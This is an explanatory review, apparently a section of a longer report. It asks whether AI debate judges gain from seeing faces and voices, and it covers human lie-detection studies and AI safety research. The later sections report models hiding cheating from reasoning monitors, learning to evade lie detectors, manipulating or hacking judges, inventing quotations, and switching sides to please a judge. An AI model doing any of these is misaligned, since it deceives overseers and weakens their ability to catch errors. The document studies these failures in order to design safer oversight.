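Bogaard and colleagues ran a similar test with longer statements, averaging 95 seconds. They asked 246 people to judge true and invented accounts of a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. The medium made no significant difference. Whether they watched, listened or read, people recognised between 58% and 61% of the true accounts and between 37% and 39% of the invented ones. The researchers had expected those who watched a video to do worst, because gestures and expressions would distract them from the words.

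The medium didn't affect trust in this experiment either. However, all the participants had answered questions about a list of verbal signs of lying before they judged anything. This may have hidden a disadvantage of video by making viewers pay more attention to the words than they normally would.

Results on trust are inconsistent. Evanoff and colleagues' students were more trusting when they read, while Bogaard and colleagues found no difference. In the five earlier comparisons that Bond and DePaulo combined, people trusted transcripts less than video with sound. These results don't justify assuming that text makes people either more suspicious or more gullible.

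### Veiled witnesses

Some judges in the United States, Britain and Canada have barred witnesses from testifying in a niqab, a veil that covers the face, partly because they thought a court needs to see a face to detect lies. Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016) tested this belief in *Less is more?*. They randomly assigned women to lie or tell the truth while wearing a niqab, a hijab (which covers the head but not the face) or no veil. The 232 Canadians who judged them were more accurate when the women wore a niqab or hijab than when they wore no veil. A second experiment with 291 people in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands partly repeated this result.

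Leach and colleagues suggest that veils may even improve lie detection. That could be because faces mostly mislead people, but hijabs, which leave the face visible, seemed to help too. Different women also wore each type of veil, so one group may have been easier to read. *Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, a smaller experiment with 90 judges, found that people relied more on a witness's words when she wore a niqab but were neither more nor less accurate. Together, these studies don't support the idea that covering the face makes lies harder to detect, and they offer only weak evidence that it makes them easier to detect.

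A veil can also affect whether people believe a witness. Fahmy, Snook and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Truth*, filmed a woman giving the same testimony about a sexual assault with her head bare, in a hijab, in a niqab and in a balaclava. Among 120 students, covering her face had no significant effect and wearing a hijab or niqab made her more credible, although the researchers had expected both to make her less credible. The balaclava hid her face too, so the students were apparently responding to what the Muslim clothing suggested about her. Only 30 students saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of hiding the face.

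### Accuracy, trust and verdicts

People arguing about remote testimony often confuse three outcomes. Accuracy is how well a judge or juror can tell true testimony from false. Trust is how much they believe the witness, rightly or wrongly. The decision is the final verdict or order, which also depends on the other evidence and the law. A video link can affect one outcome without affecting the others.

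Orcutt and colleagues measured all three in a 2001 experiment, described in the Scottish Government's *Pre-recorded evidence and juror decision-making*. Seventy children aged seven to nine played games with a man while making a video. Some showed the camera their bare arms, toes and belly buttons, and others showed only their sleeves, shoes and belt buckles. Three weeks later, the children testified about this at a courthouse, either in open court or by closed-circuit television. The researchers had told some of them to lie. The jurors were 987 people from the local community, who watched in groups of about 12.

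| Outcome | Closed-circuit television compared with open court |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Jurors were no worse at detecting lies |
| Trust | Children seemed less honest, less accurate and less intelligent |
| Decision | Jurors were less inclined to convict before discussing the case, but there was no significant difference afterwards |

Discussion among jurors seems to have reduced the effect of the television link. Jurors who mention a vague feeling that a child was unconvincing may struggle to defend it when asked for a reason. But the experiment had only about 80 groups, so it could have missed a moderate effect on the final verdicts.

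Hearing other evidence can have a similar effect to discussion. Ross and colleagues (1994), whose work the same review covers, showed 300 students a full simulated trial in which a ten-year-old accused her father of sexual assault. The students were equally likely to convict whether she testified in front of him in open court, behind a screen or by live link. Another 300 students, who gave a verdict straight after the child's testimony, were more likely to convict if she had testified in open court.

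Jurors may distrust children on a screen partly because they expect too much of them. McAuliff and Kovera (2012) found that people expected a child using a live link to be more confident and less fidgety than one in the courtroom. Observers of real trials have found no reliable difference between the two settings in children's confidence, cooperation or level of detail. Jurors may therefore be suspicious of nervousness in a child on a screen that they would consider natural in court.

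The review also describes 93 real trials in England and Wales. The proportion of guilty verdicts did not differ significantly between trials where children gave their main evidence live and trials where they gave it on videotape. This is reassuring, but 93 trials are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points, and the children were not randomly assigned to video.

The findings on accuracy support video less than they first appear to. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis which found that adults generally do no better than chance at detecting children's lies. A television link can't reduce accuracy much when it is already so low.

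### Expert witnesses and bad connections

Experiments with adult witnesses have also found little effect on trust, at least when the technology works. In *Does Convenience Come with a Price?*, Jones, Patel and colleagues (2022) showed 275 people a mock trial in which a forensic psychologist testified in court, by video or by telephone. They expected the telephone to make the expert less credible, but ratings did not differ between the three versions.

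Everyone in this experiment watched a recording, however, so even those who saw the expert testify "in court" were not in the room. The experiment might therefore have missed something that only people in the same room would feel. It compared impressions of different kinds of testimony and did not test whether people could tell a good expert opinion from a bad one. People who had a stronger sense that the expert was present gave higher ratings, but they may have felt this because they already liked the expert.

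In *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, Bild, Redman and colleagues found in three experiments with 593 people that poor sound reduces trust. In the first, listeners heard two children describe a visit to the doctor and a trip to the cinema, one in a clear recording and the other in a recording with an echo. On a five-point scale, they rated the children's credibility, reliability and trustworthiness at an average of 4.07 when the sound was clear and 3.72 when it echoed. The researchers varied which child's recording had the echo, so the difference was not due to one child being more convincing.

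The second experiment tested what listeners remembered. With clear sound, they correctly recognised 72% of the statements the child had made and wrongly "remembered" 32% of those the child had not made. With an echo, the figures were 66% and 38%, even though test listeners had transcribed the echoing recordings accurately. The effect was much weaker when listeners knew they would be given a memory test, which suggests that they could make up for the echo by paying closer attention.

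In the third experiment, people read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school, then heard two witnesses disagree about how far away the car was when the child ran into the road. One witness's audio was clear and the other's echoed. Participants' ratings of the driver's guilt moved towards the clearer witness's account. Mishearing doesn't explain this, because Bild and colleagues counted only the 118 people who could correctly state both distances. That excluded more than 40% of participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

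The echo gave one side an advantage that had nothing to do with the evidence. If both witnesses had sounded equally bad, the effects might have cancelled out, although jurors would probably have remembered less of the case. A court that allows remote witnesses therefore needs to worry about unequal connections as well as poor ones. Unlike these accidental problems, the restrictions in AI debate are deliberate, and a written debate with the same length limit for both sides avoids this kind of unfairness.

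### Bail hearings by video

In a real hearing, a video link may change much more than what the judge sees. In June 1999, the bond court in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began holding bail hearings by closed-circuit television. Newly arrested people stayed in a basement cellblock, and the judge saw them on a monitor. In *Efficiency and Cost*, Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010) studied the effect on bail and, according to NBC Chicago, found that bail amounts for most felonies had risen by 65% since video hearings began.

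The increase is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of video from everything else that changed over the same period. The UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Impact of remote bail proceedings on bail decisions* notes that murder, manslaughter and sexual assault cases continued to have live hearings. These cases offer an imperfect comparison, since judges may treat such serious charges differently anyway. The study also covered only felonies and the amount of bail, so it can't show what happened in minor cases or to other conditions of release.

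Short hearings are another possible cause. The radio reporter Rob Wildeboer argued that judges set high bail because hearings often lasted less than 30 seconds, which is too little time to work out whether someone is dangerous. This could explain the increase only if hearings became shorter when video arrived. If short hearings were the cause, bringing people to the courtroom for the same 30 seconds might not have helped much.

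Bail amounts don't measure how accurately judges detect lies. A bail judge mainly has to predict what someone will do after release, and the higher amounts could have reflected better or worse predictions.

### Deportation hearings by video

US immigration courts provide much more data. Eagly's *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* compared video and in-person cases of people in detention. It drew on almost 154,000 decisions from 2011 and 2012, according to Prison Legal News. People with video hearings were more likely to be deported, yet judges did not reject their claims at a higher rate. The World's *Advocates worry about 'assembly-line justice' as video replaces some court hearings* (2018) reports her finding that asylum applicants were just as likely to succeed by video as in person.

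The explanation is that people with video hearings were less likely to apply for permission to stay. Detained people who appeared in person were 90% more likely to apply and 35% more likely to have a lawyer. Suppose judges approve half of all applications, and 20 of 100 people with video hearings apply, compared with 38 of 100 who appear in person. Then 10 people in the video group and 19 in the in-person group can stay, even though the judges treat every application alike.

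In the immigration courts, people who appeared by video often didn't make claims they might have made in a courtroom. A study that looked only at how judges respond to testimony would miss this. *Remote Testimonial Fact-Finding* (Danser, Greiner and Guo, 2023) reviewed the research with jury trials in mind and concluded that video has little or no effect on how people decide or on how well they detect lies. That may be true when a jury hears the same testimony by video as it would in person.

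It isn't certain that video caused people to give up. Detention centres that use video may be further from cities, where most lawyers work, and people without a lawyer may not know what they can apply for. Besides relying heavily on video, courts for detained people differ from ordinary immigration courts in having targets for finishing cases quickly, limited public access, and judges who are more likely to have worked as prosecutors (Eagly and Shafer, 2024). Eagly compared detained people only with one another, which removes some of these differences but not necessarily all.

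The way a medium is chosen can bias comparisons between media. Immigration judges decide whether to hold a hearing in person, by video or by telephone, according to the US Government Accountability Office. If they choose video for cases that already look simple or hopeless, those cases will end in deportation more often whatever the medium.

Even the equal approval rates are hard to interpret, because people who apply despite the obstacles of a video hearing may have stronger claims than the larger group who apply in person. If so, fair judges would approve a higher share of the video applications, and equal rates could mean that the actual judges were harder on people they saw on a screen.

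## What signs of error or deceit can an AI's argument carry?

Even with human witnesses, a judge can learn little about honesty from a face and a voice, and only under three conditions. Lying has to put the witness in a different state from telling the truth, such as a more frightened one. That state has to show in ways the witness can't fully control, and the judge has to read it correctly. With an AI, the second condition normally fails because the system or its designers choose the voice and the face.

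In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people spoke with GPT-4o, which wrote the words that a separate speech model read aloud. Any sign inside GPT-4o that a claim was doubtful could reach the listener only through those words, which a transcript also contains.

An animated face can be even further removed from an AI's argument than its voice is. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that calculates an avatar's state from simple features of the AI's audio. Any of three programs can then draw that state, in 3D, in 2D or with ordinary web-page styling. The avatar's state therefore reflects only the sound. If the sound was generated from text, neither the voice nor the face gives any evidence about honesty beyond what a reader of the text already has.

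The argument is weaker for newer systems that generate speech directly, since their tone could in principle vary with whatever the model is computing. Researchers could test this by comparing recordings of true and false claims. But any difference they found might not last, because a developer who wants the assistant to sound confident can train away its hesitation. Pauses are also an unreliable sign, since an AI may answer late either because it reasoned for longer or because the servers were busy.

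### Reading, hearing or seeing the AI

Removing an AI's voice and face should therefore do little to reduce a judge's accuracy, though it might change how much the judge trusts the AI. No published debate experiment seems to have compared judges who read the AI debaters' arguments with judges who heard or saw the same debaters. The closest evidence comes from persuasion experiments, which measure whether people changed their minds or choices, not whether they got closer to the truth.

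Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to six groups. Four groups talked with an avatar about sustainable shopping, one typed to a chatbot, and one had no conversation. Before and after, everyone chose between products with more or less packaging in a simulated shop. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and an avatar of an unnamed woman, because both had a neutral persona and the same facts. People who talked to the avatar picked about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four. The chatbot group did no better than the group that had no conversation.

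Yet people rated the avatar and the chatbot almost equally trustworthy, at 4.62 and 4.57 on a seven-point scale. Asking judges how much they trust an AI probably won't show an overseer whether its face is swaying them.

The avatar added a face, a voice and spoken replies at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The effect was also narrow, as the avatar of the woman did not change people's general attitudes to the environment significantly more than the chatbot did.

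Another of the avatars was a stylised beluga whale that talked about its Arctic home. People gave it an average of 5.26 for expertise, against 4.45 for the woman, although both had the same facts about packaging. The whale had a different script, so its looks may not be the reason for the higher rating, and people may not mean the same thing by "expertise" when they rate a whale. Either way, its apparent expertise came from the designers' choice of character.

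Smaller experiments have found no clear advantage for a voice or face. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI version of themselves 30 years older. Some typed, some heard a clone of their own voice, and some saw a moving avatar. Ratings of trust and persuasiveness did not differ significantly, but with 23 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The medium also changed the topics, with typed conversations mostly about careers and business and spoken ones turning more often to life and the future. Unless researchers keep the words the same, differences between media can therefore come from what was said.

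In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people trusted a voice without a face slightly more than a virtual human (7.5 against 7.05 out of 10), but the gap was small compared with the variation in individual ratings. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 could change people's beliefs both by text (32 people) and by voice (24 people). The study compared each group with people who had discussed something unrelated, so it doesn't show whether text or voice works better. The voice group could also read a transcript.

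An AI can persuade people without a voice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models using only typed messages changed people's political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. Telling people who wrote a message may not make them more cautious. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), labels changed who readers thought had written a message about policy, but did not significantly change how much it persuaded them.

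Together, these results give a modest reason to leave faces and voices out of debates. Faces and voices might increase a debater's influence, and nothing suggests they would help a judge tell which debater is right. If a judge needs audio, for example because of poor eyesight, giving both debaters the same voice would at least avoid favouring one of them.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

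An AI's words might reveal insincerity, even though it has no facial expressions to read. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between sincere and insincere arguments. They asked four models questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and treated each model's most frequent answer in five attempts as its belief. The models then debated one another before a weaker AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for positions they held, both in debate and in consultancy.

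This fits the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but there is another explanation. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, across different pairs of models and with the sides swapped. It seems that either the judge already favored that side or the side was easier to defend. The debaters and the judge were probably trained on similar text. If they lean the same way, the sincere debater will tend to win even if its sincerity makes no difference to its arguments.

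The questions in the experiment also had no right answers, so it can't show that sincere arguments are more often true. A model that sincerely believes something false would presumably have the same advantage. The advantage appears only in averages over many debates, and a judge in a single debate doesn't know which side each model believes.

Judging the arguments by their quality could even mislead. When GPT-5 compared unlabeled sincere and insincere arguments by the same model, it tended to rate the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The insincere arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far the comparison with human psychology holds.

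Frantzi and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. They had people in the UK spend about ten minutes discussing with GPT-4o whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When GPT-4o wasn't told to take a side, it moved people towards "not far enough", which suggests that it leans that way. In some conversations, the researchers told it to defend one side or the other. They then used another AI model to code the transcripts.

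| | Arguing "not far enough" | Arguing "too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards GPT-4o's side, on an 11-point scale | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Conversations in which it cited evidence | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations in which it hedged | 66% or fewer | 89% |
| Conversations in which it changed the subject to avoid a point | 27% or fewer | 55% |
| Conversations in which it addressed the reasons of people who disagreed | 83% | 25% |

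Here the model cited less evidence and dodged more when it argued against its apparent leaning. In the debates, models arguing against their beliefs cited more evidence and engaged more with the other side. The difference may arise because debaters face an opponent who will point out a dodge, but the experiments also used different models and topics. Anyone who trusted the side with more evidence would have favoured the sincere argument here and the insincere one in the debates.

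People rated GPT-4o as equally persuasive on both sides, even though it changed their opinions more than twice as much on one side. A reader could have found the evasions by rereading the text. The evasions may have had nothing to do with belief, since Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far". But in a debate, an ignored objection is worth showing to the judge whatever the reason it was ignored, so that the judge can assess it.

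Hedging is harder to use as a sign of error or deceit. It went with the less persuasive side here, but Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits not knowing the answer and can defend that admission. If nobody can win by admitting ignorance, debates on questions that are too hard will produce confident wrong answers. The debater has to justify its doubt, since otherwise "nobody can know" would win every time.

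An overseer can make better use of a model's beliefs than a judge can, because the overseer can ask about them before the debate. Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend. When they described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, the model often switched to the side the judge would like. Without that description, it rarely departed from its earlier answers. So an overseer should ask a model what it thinks before telling it anything about who will judge.

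### Contradictions between copies

Questioning isolated copies of a debater can expose contradictions, but an honest model may contradict itself too. Carro and colleagues reworded each of 300 questions to see whether four models that had been given no reason to lie would keep the same answers. They dropped 155 of the questions because at least one model changed its answer.

Most of those questions were moral dilemmas, and answers to factual questions are probably more stable. Even so, a judge needs to know how often copies of the same model disagree on similar questions when they are answering honestly.

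Agreement between copies of a model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copies have the same training. If one learned something false from it, they all did, so a hundred matching answers may show only that the model is consistent. Asking a different model would be more informative, though it may have learned the same mistake from the same sources.

### Does written reasoning show how the model decided?

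Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could be much more revealing than a tone of voice, since a model that plans to mislead a judge might write the plan down. But the written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

A model's reasoning can look complete and still leave out what decided its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

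An explicit plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, while innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of honesty. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, also from 2025, OpenAI researchers had one model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, but only 60% when it just saw what the model did. The researchers then penalised the watched model in training for reasoning that looked suspicious. With enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

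If the judge in a debate reads the debaters' reasoning and it affects who wins, training will reward reasoning that looks good to judges. Letting the opponent read and quote the reasoning has the same effect indirectly. It could also hurt honest debaters, who may write down a doubt, check it and reject it, because the opponent could then quote the doubt alone.

When Google DeepMind trained models with debate, it kept the debaters' reasoning from both, which avoids rewarding the debaters directly for how that reasoning looks. The overseer can still read the reasoning, provided that what they find doesn't go straight back into the debaters' scores. Restricting what the judge sees in this case helps preserve evidence for the overseer.

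### Reading a model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. Like a nervous witness's trembling hands, they aren't meant for an audience, and they are far more detailed than anything visible in a person.

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that debaters could see each other's activations. This makes most sense if the debaters are copies of one model, because they then encode information in the same way. If Alice's activations suggested that she treated one of her claims as doubtful, Bob could attack that claim first. He would still have to show the judge what is wrong with it, so the judge would not have to interpret the activations or trust Bob's interpretation of them.

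Trusted software has to read the activations because Bob could also lie about them. Without it, "Her activations show that she knows this is false" is no better than any other unsupported claim. No debate experiment seems to have tried sharing activations, so we don't know whether a debater could learn to use them. Sharing activations also wouldn't help with an obfuscated argument if neither debater represents any particular step as false.

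Researchers have made more progress with lie detectors, which are usually simple classifiers trained on activations from honest and dishonest answers. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Apollo Research, 2025) tested such a detector on Llama 3.3 70B. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies in the tests, far more than any human judge catches from demeanour.

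Like a human judge, though, the detector would make mostly false accusations if lies were rare. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, it would raise about ten false alarms for every lie it caught. Its alarms would be much more reliable in experiments that assign one debater to the wrong answer, because half the debaters are then defending something false, so results from those experiments would overstate how reliable the alarms are in ordinary use.

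Tests on ordinary replies don't show whether a deceit detector would work in debate, where each debater is told to defend an assigned answer, right or wrong. The detector might respond to the advocacy itself and flag both sides, or classify advocacy as harmless and flag neither. Even a perfect detector of deceit would miss honest mistakes, which can mislead a judge just as badly.

Detectors can also fail on material unlike their training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), detectors that worked on simple statements did badly on similar statements with a "not" added. The newer detectors are better, but a debate contains quotations, hypothetical cases and descriptions of the other side's view, all of which may include false sentences that nobody is asserting.

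Training is again the most serious risk. In Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a lie detector helped decide which answers training rewarded. Some of the resulting models became honest, but others learned to get past the detector, and in some cases deceived more than 85% of the time. Honesty was more likely when the detector missed few lies and when the training method kept the model close to its original behaviour. A detector's test results from before training may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works afterwards. Activations are informative because the speaker can't control them, which is also why demeanour is supposed to be informative, but training against a detector can give a model that control.

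### What a judge would need to see

A judge can use these signs only if the interface also shows what else could explain them. A red light marked "lying" would be worse than useless if it also came on for honest debaters and the judge did not know how often.

| Sign | What the judge should see | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored objection | The objection next to the reply, with the words that were supposed to answer it | The debater ran out of space |
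| Contradiction between copies | Both answers in full, the exact questions, and how many copies the opponent asked | The question was ambiguous, or the model is unsure |
| Alarm from a lie detector | How often it flags right and wrong debaters in similar debates | The detector is reacting to advocacy or to a quotation |

The table omits written reasoning because the overseer is usually the better person to read it. The overseer may also be the better person to see detector alarms in debates used for training, because every alarm that changes a verdict teaches the debaters what to avoid. In a debate that serves only to answer a question, the verdict doesn't train anyone, so there is less reason to withhold the alarms from the judge.

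The interface should also link each sign to the claim it concerns. If a detector flags Alice's third sentence, the judge should ask for the evidence behind that sentence rather than treat Alice as a liar, because she may be right about everything else and Bob may have made more errors.

Designers would need to test each sign on debates with known answers, showing it to some judges and not to others. An accurate sign can still make verdicts worse if judges rely on it too much, or make no difference if they ignore it, as some AI judges did with the warnings on unverified quotes.

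## Do short text-only statements protect a judge from manipulation?

An AI with no voice or face can still manipulate a judge through what it writes. In the worst case, a message would lead the judge to do something dangerous, such as helping the AI get around its restrictions. In a more ordinary case, the judge stays in control but picks the wrong winner because that side argued more cleverly. The designers of debate proposed short statements to guard against the worst case, but nearly all the experiments study the ordinary one.

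Irving and colleagues accept that a strong enough AI might talk a person into dangerous acts through text alone, but they think it unlikely that a single short sentence could do it. If every statement is short, Alice has to spread an attack over several turns, and Bob can use his turns in between to win the debate by pointing out what she is trying to do.

A debater can counter an opponent's attempt to manipulate the judge only if he recognises it and the judge is still willing to listen to him. Irving and colleagues suggest that an AI learning to manipulate judges might be detectable at first, for example because it suddenly wins every debate in which it speaks first. But detection would come too late if one success was enough to free the AI from human control. They also worry that debates might stay safe only because neither debater ever tries an attack, in which case the first attempt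 could succeed. They offer no experiment to support their view of short sentences.

### How short is short enough?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, has also described a much stricter limit for a related method called iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, an overseer splits a task into parts and hands them to AI assistants, and developers then train a new assistant to do what the whole team did. Christiano worried that an input such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could corrupt an overseer. Because the method uses many copies of the overseer, one corrupted copy could pass the attack on to the others.

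The essay *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains Christiano's solution, a low-bandwidth overseer. This overseer may read only messages from a set small enough to test for dangerous inputs. It may forward other messages to another copy of itself, but only without reading them. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ (100 million) messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe.

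Two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ possible messages. At ten seconds each, about 140 people could read them all in a working year. Nobody could read 10³⁰ messages, and ordinary length limits in debate allow even more.

The number of possible English messages of a given length depends on how predictable English is. If each character carries about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, 250 characters allow 2²⁵⁰ messages, or roughly 10⁷⁵. The essay assumes English is more predictable and equates Christiano's range with 10 to 38 words of typical text. The table applies both estimates to length limits that debate researchers have used.

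| What the judge reads | Messages at one bit per character | Messages at the essay's rate |
|---|---|---|
| One argument of 250 characters (about 40 words) | 10⁷⁵ | 10³² |
| One turn of 150 words | 10²⁷¹ | 10¹¹⁸ |
| A debate of six such turns | 10¹⁶²⁶ | 10⁷¹¹ |

Even at the essay's rate, a 250-character argument is above the size that Christiano thought unsafe. The count measures how hard it is to test every message, not how many are harmful, so it doesn't show that such arguments are dangerous. But nobody can rule out a harmful one by testing them all, and an ordinary debate therefore has to rely on the opponent and on the judge's good sense.

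Limiting an overseer to 10⁸ possible messages would make some tasks harder. An overseer who sees only small pieces of a sentence can't translate it as well as someone who sees all of it, because people draw on knowledge of the whole that they can't fully put into words. A table listing the overseer's response to each message could replace the overseer entirely, so designers would have to work out explicit procedures for tasks that people normally do by feel, including answering hard philosophical questions.

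Christiano thinks careful procedures could recover some of this ability. He played three rounds of a game much like the cat-or-dog debate and came to believe that the honest player could win quite easily. This is encouraging for debates about pictures, but it only works if someone can describe a cat's ear in terms of lines and angles.

In a less encouraging experiment from 2020, William Saunders and colleagues gave each judge only one step of an argument, whereas a judge in an ordinary debate sees how the steps fit together. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges in the experiment could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

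### Rhetoric that fits in a few sentences

A debater can win unfairly without taking control of a judge's mind. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four rhetorical devices in written debates about detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side had three turns, in which it set out the facts, made its case and wrote a rebuttal.

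The researchers then had an AI rewrite one side's case and rebuttal to use one of the devices. They did this equally often for the honest and dishonest sides, to separate the effect of the device from the effect of being right. This gave 64 debates with a device and four without. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story and earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit.

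| Device | What the rewritten side did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Wrote more and added a reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Used earlier information to fix a first impression | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
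| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

If each side would otherwise win half the time, a shift of 8.6 points means a side using a device would win about 59% of the time. The combined effect is statistically clear. No single device had a significant effect, but at most about 80 people judged each one, so the experiment can't show which devices work.

A word limit would restrict verbosity but not the other three. "Either the coach took him or he ran away" is a false choice in nine words, and jargon can make a sentence shorter.

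Two features of the experiment probably made the devices look stronger than they would be in practice. Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. They also left the opponent's text unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent had no chance to point out the device. The experiment therefore shows that short rhetoric can sway people, but it doesn't test Irving and colleagues' claim that an opponent can expose manipulation.

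Few people noticed the devices. When asked after their verdict, 30% correctly named the side that had used one, and 11% named the right type of device. Those who correctly named that side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a device may help people resist it, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

Speaking order may have mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each of the four stories kept the same speaking order throughout, so some of this difference could come from the stories.

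People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards physical evidence, perhaps with a checklist. Nobody has tested whether this would help, and the link may exist only because careful readers tend to look at physical evidence anyway.

### One sentence can change an AI judge's verdict

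AI judges can be even easier to persuade. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine leading models on tasks such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. The judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts when the objections were scripted, and 62% to 91% when another AI adapted its arguments to the conversation.

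The most effective opening was a single short sentence that gave no evidence, a made-up claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed. Judges dropped about 27% of their verdicts after hearing it once. Repeating the question or changing it in trivial ways altered only 2% to 9%.

The number of turns mattered too. Repeating the same mild objection had little further effect after the second turn, but the adaptive persuader kept gaining with every turn. This supports limiting how many turns a debater gets with a judge, which is different from limiting the length of each statement.

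Most of the changes were for the worse, partly because a judge who is right four times out of five has more right verdicts to change than wrong ones. The researchers also chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates would probably be lower on easier items. And no opponent was there to tell the judges that the three reviewers didn't exist.

A debate can avoid some of this pressure if the judge gives a verdict only once, at the end, and neither debater can respond to it. Debaters could still invent reviewers during the debate. To stop that, the rules would have to treat claims about what other people think like claims about a source, and give them no weight unless the judge can check them.

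### Training a model to win over its judge

The researchers in these experiments chose the methods of persuasion, but a model in training can discover a judge's weaknesses on its own. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied how it develops without an opponent. Two small models learned to solve school mathematics problems, and an AI judge that couldn't see the correct answers set the reward for each solution.

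The table shows how the smaller model's results on problems left out of its training changed over 150 training steps with four of the judges.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |

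When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers, its accuracy stayed close to 33%. The weaker judges' rewards therefore seem to have caused the large drops in accuracy.

The solutions were limited to 256 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 190 words. The strongest judge in the table accepted a solution from the larger model that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The solution explained each number correctly in a few plain sentences. It does not look like an attack, and a shorter limit would not have helped the judge notice the wrong sum.

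Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less badly by the models in the end (a correlation of −0.69). Wang couldn't establish whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model it judges. The models were tiny by current standards, so the speed of the decline may not carry over to larger ones.

An opponent should help here, because it has a reason to point out the wrong sum. Kenton and colleagues found this in their 2026 training experiment with larger models. Without a critic, the solver began writing comments made to look like the judge's. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

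This behaviour didn't develop with a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the solver stayed near its peak instead of getting worse. This stability is more useful in practice, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. Their word limit stopped the critic from winning through sheer length, but it didn't make the critic honest. The critic learned to complain about ambiguities in a problem's wording, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

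When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic behaved worse. It invented quotations, falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in capital letters. All of this fitted within the word limit, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Quote-checking software would also have caught the invented quotations, whatever their length.

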